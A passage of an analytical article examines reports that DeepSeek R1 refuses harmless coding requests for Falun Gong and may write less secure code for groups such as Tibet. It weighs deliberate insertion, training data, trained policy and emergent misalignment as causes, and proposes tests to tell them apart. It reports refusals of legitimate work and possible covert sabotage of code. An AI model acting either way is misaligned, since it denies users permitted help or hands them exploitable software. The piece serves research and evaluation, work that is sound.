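CrowdStrike has much stronger evidence for a different behaviour. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. In a single configuration, that would be about 112 refusals out of 250, far too many to be due to chance, even after correcting for 120 comparisons. A refusal is also much easier to recognise than a security flaw.

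CrowdStrike found that R1 had often written a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, sometimes with code, before answering that it couldn't assist. In one passage, R1 described Falun Gong as a sensitive group and wrote that helping "might be against policies", but then continued with the technical work. The refusals therefore didn't come from an inability to do the task. CrowdStrike calls this behaviour an "intrinsic kill switch".

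Ordinary post-training could produce this behaviour, although the term suggests that somebody designed it. If the training rewarded refusals in final answers but put little weight on the reasoning before them, a model might learn to plan normally and then refuse. An evaluator could test what triggers the refusal by giving R1 its own finished plan with the group's name removed. If R1 then writes the code, the refusal depends on the group's name being present when it answers. If R1 still refuses, something else in the plan is enough to trigger the refusal.

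The refusals depend on the request. In Kroiz and Singh's software-repair test, R1 kept working for a company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology, and began to refuse only when they added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". The refusals may also depend on where the model is hosted. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. R1's answers differed significantly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but those of a copy hosted by Amazon did not. That study measured differences in answers, not refusals to write code, so it doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's test of the raw weights, but its result means that a replication has to record where the model ran.

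The refusals most likely come from a trained policy. China's rules for AI services give DeepSeek a reason to have one, and a fixed apology from an assistant is typical of post-training. Later DeepSeek models seem to follow the same kind of policy. In an example from Booz Allen, V4-Pro's reasoning mentioned China's ban on Falun Gong and ended in a decision to decline. Tom's Hardware reports that R1 also refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State, so the policy may cover banned organisations in general and block harmless code for Falun Gong as a side effect. Secret insertion is still possible, but it isn't needed to explain the refusals.

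### Four explanations for the insecure code

If the effect is real at all, the insecure code needs a separate explanation from the refusals, because a company that trains a model to refuse certain customers hasn't necessarily trained it to sabotage their software.

Under deliberate insertion, somebody secretly trained R1 to write flawed code for particular groups. If ordinary data is responsible, R1 learned to associate those groups with poor code, or it writes worse code whenever a prompt contains an unusual detail. Under a trained policy, DeepSeek taught R1 to give these groups less help, and weaker code is one form of that. (A secret rule that demanded flawed code would count as deliberate insertion.)

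CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is a side effect of training, related to emergent misalignment. Training R1 to favour the Chinese government may have taught it to associate names such as Falun Gong with something bad, so that it behaves badly when they appear in a prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that an ordinary context can trigger misbehaviour in a DeepSeek model. After training on insecure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 seemed well behaved unless the system prompt was about coding. But in that experiment insecure code caused the wider misbehaviour, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation requires political training to cause insecure code. A direct test would train a clean model on political refusals alone and compare the security of the code it writes for Falun Gong before and after.

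The four explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | DeepSeek's base model | Distilled Llama against the original Llama | Version retrained to remove censorship | Placebo groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate insertion | No effect, unless it began in the general training text | New effect only if R1's training answers carried the flaws | Effect probably survives, because the retraining targeted political answers | No effect outside the chosen targets |
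| Ordinary data | Effect already present | Both show it if the association is common on the web | Effect survives | Similar effect for other obscure or disliked groups |
| Trained policy | No effect | Only the distilled model shows it, if the answers carried the rule | Effect weakens if the retraining reached the rule | No effect for groups outside the rule |
| Side effect of policy training | No effect | Only the distilled model shows it, if the answers carried the attitude | Effect weakens along with the refusals | Effect may spread to groups that resemble the disfavoured ones |

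The evaluator would test the base model by giving it the beginning of a program, with a comment saying whom the program is for, and comparing its continuations when the comment names different users. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, isn't a substitute because it has also gone through post-training. *R1dacted* tested V3 on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and V3 censored them at a significantly lower rate. Part of that gap is expected, because the researchers chose the prompts based on R1's refusals.

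CrowdStrike says the distilled Llama's biases were similar to R1's and often more extreme, but gives no figures. If this is true, it is evidence against the bias coming from an association found only in DeepSeek's general training text, because Meta did this model's general training. However, the original Llama might show the same bias. CrowdStrike may already have the data to check this, because it tested an unnamed Western model with 70 billion weights that could be the original Llama. A new experiment comparing the two models would need about 770 answers in each of its four cells to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if one model showed the full 8.2-point effect and the other showed none. This assumes a 19% rate wherever there is no effect.

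Perplexity's R1-1776 could serve as the retrained version, provided the evaluator uses the 16-bit copy, since the 8-bit one still censored some topics. If its code for Tibet became safer while its code for neutral customers stayed the same, that would favour a trained policy or a side effect as the explanation. The comparison with neutral customers is essential because the retraining may have changed how R1 writes code in general.

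An evaluator could test the political link more directly by changing the model's internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in a DeepSeek-R1 model, and describes a test that strengthens or weakens this feature while the model answers political questions. The evaluator could weaken the same feature during the coding tasks. If the Tibet effect disappeared, R1's political training would be a more plausible cause.

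The Islamic State is the only almost universally disliked group for which CrowdStrike has published a comparison, and the result doesn't fit an explanation based only on Chinese politics. Tom's Hardware gives a flaw rate of 42.1% for code requested for the Islamic State, well above the rate for Tibet. R1 could have a general tendency to write worse code for disreputable customers. But no whole number of answers out of 250 gives 42.1%, so CrowdStrike probably left refusals out of the total. If so, the rate may be high because the tasks R1 agreed to do were ones on which its code is usually less secure.

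Better placebo groups would include an invented religious movement, a respected religious minority outside China and a remote region with no political dispute. If "based in Bhutan" raises the flaw rate as much as "based in Tibet", Chinese politics is probably not the reason. The evaluator should also vary neutral wording, because *The Language of Security* (2026) finds that removing one grammatical part of a prompt can affect the security of the code.

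The kind of flaw could also help distinguish sabotage from a general loss of quality. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) describes a test that builds each program, checks that it works and then attacks it with a known exploit, which separates code that fails from code that works but is exploitable. A competent saboteur would want the second kind, since customers soon notice a program that doesn't run. R1's invalid PHP for the institution in Tibet looks more like a general loss of quality, though a single example can't show which kind of flaw is more common.
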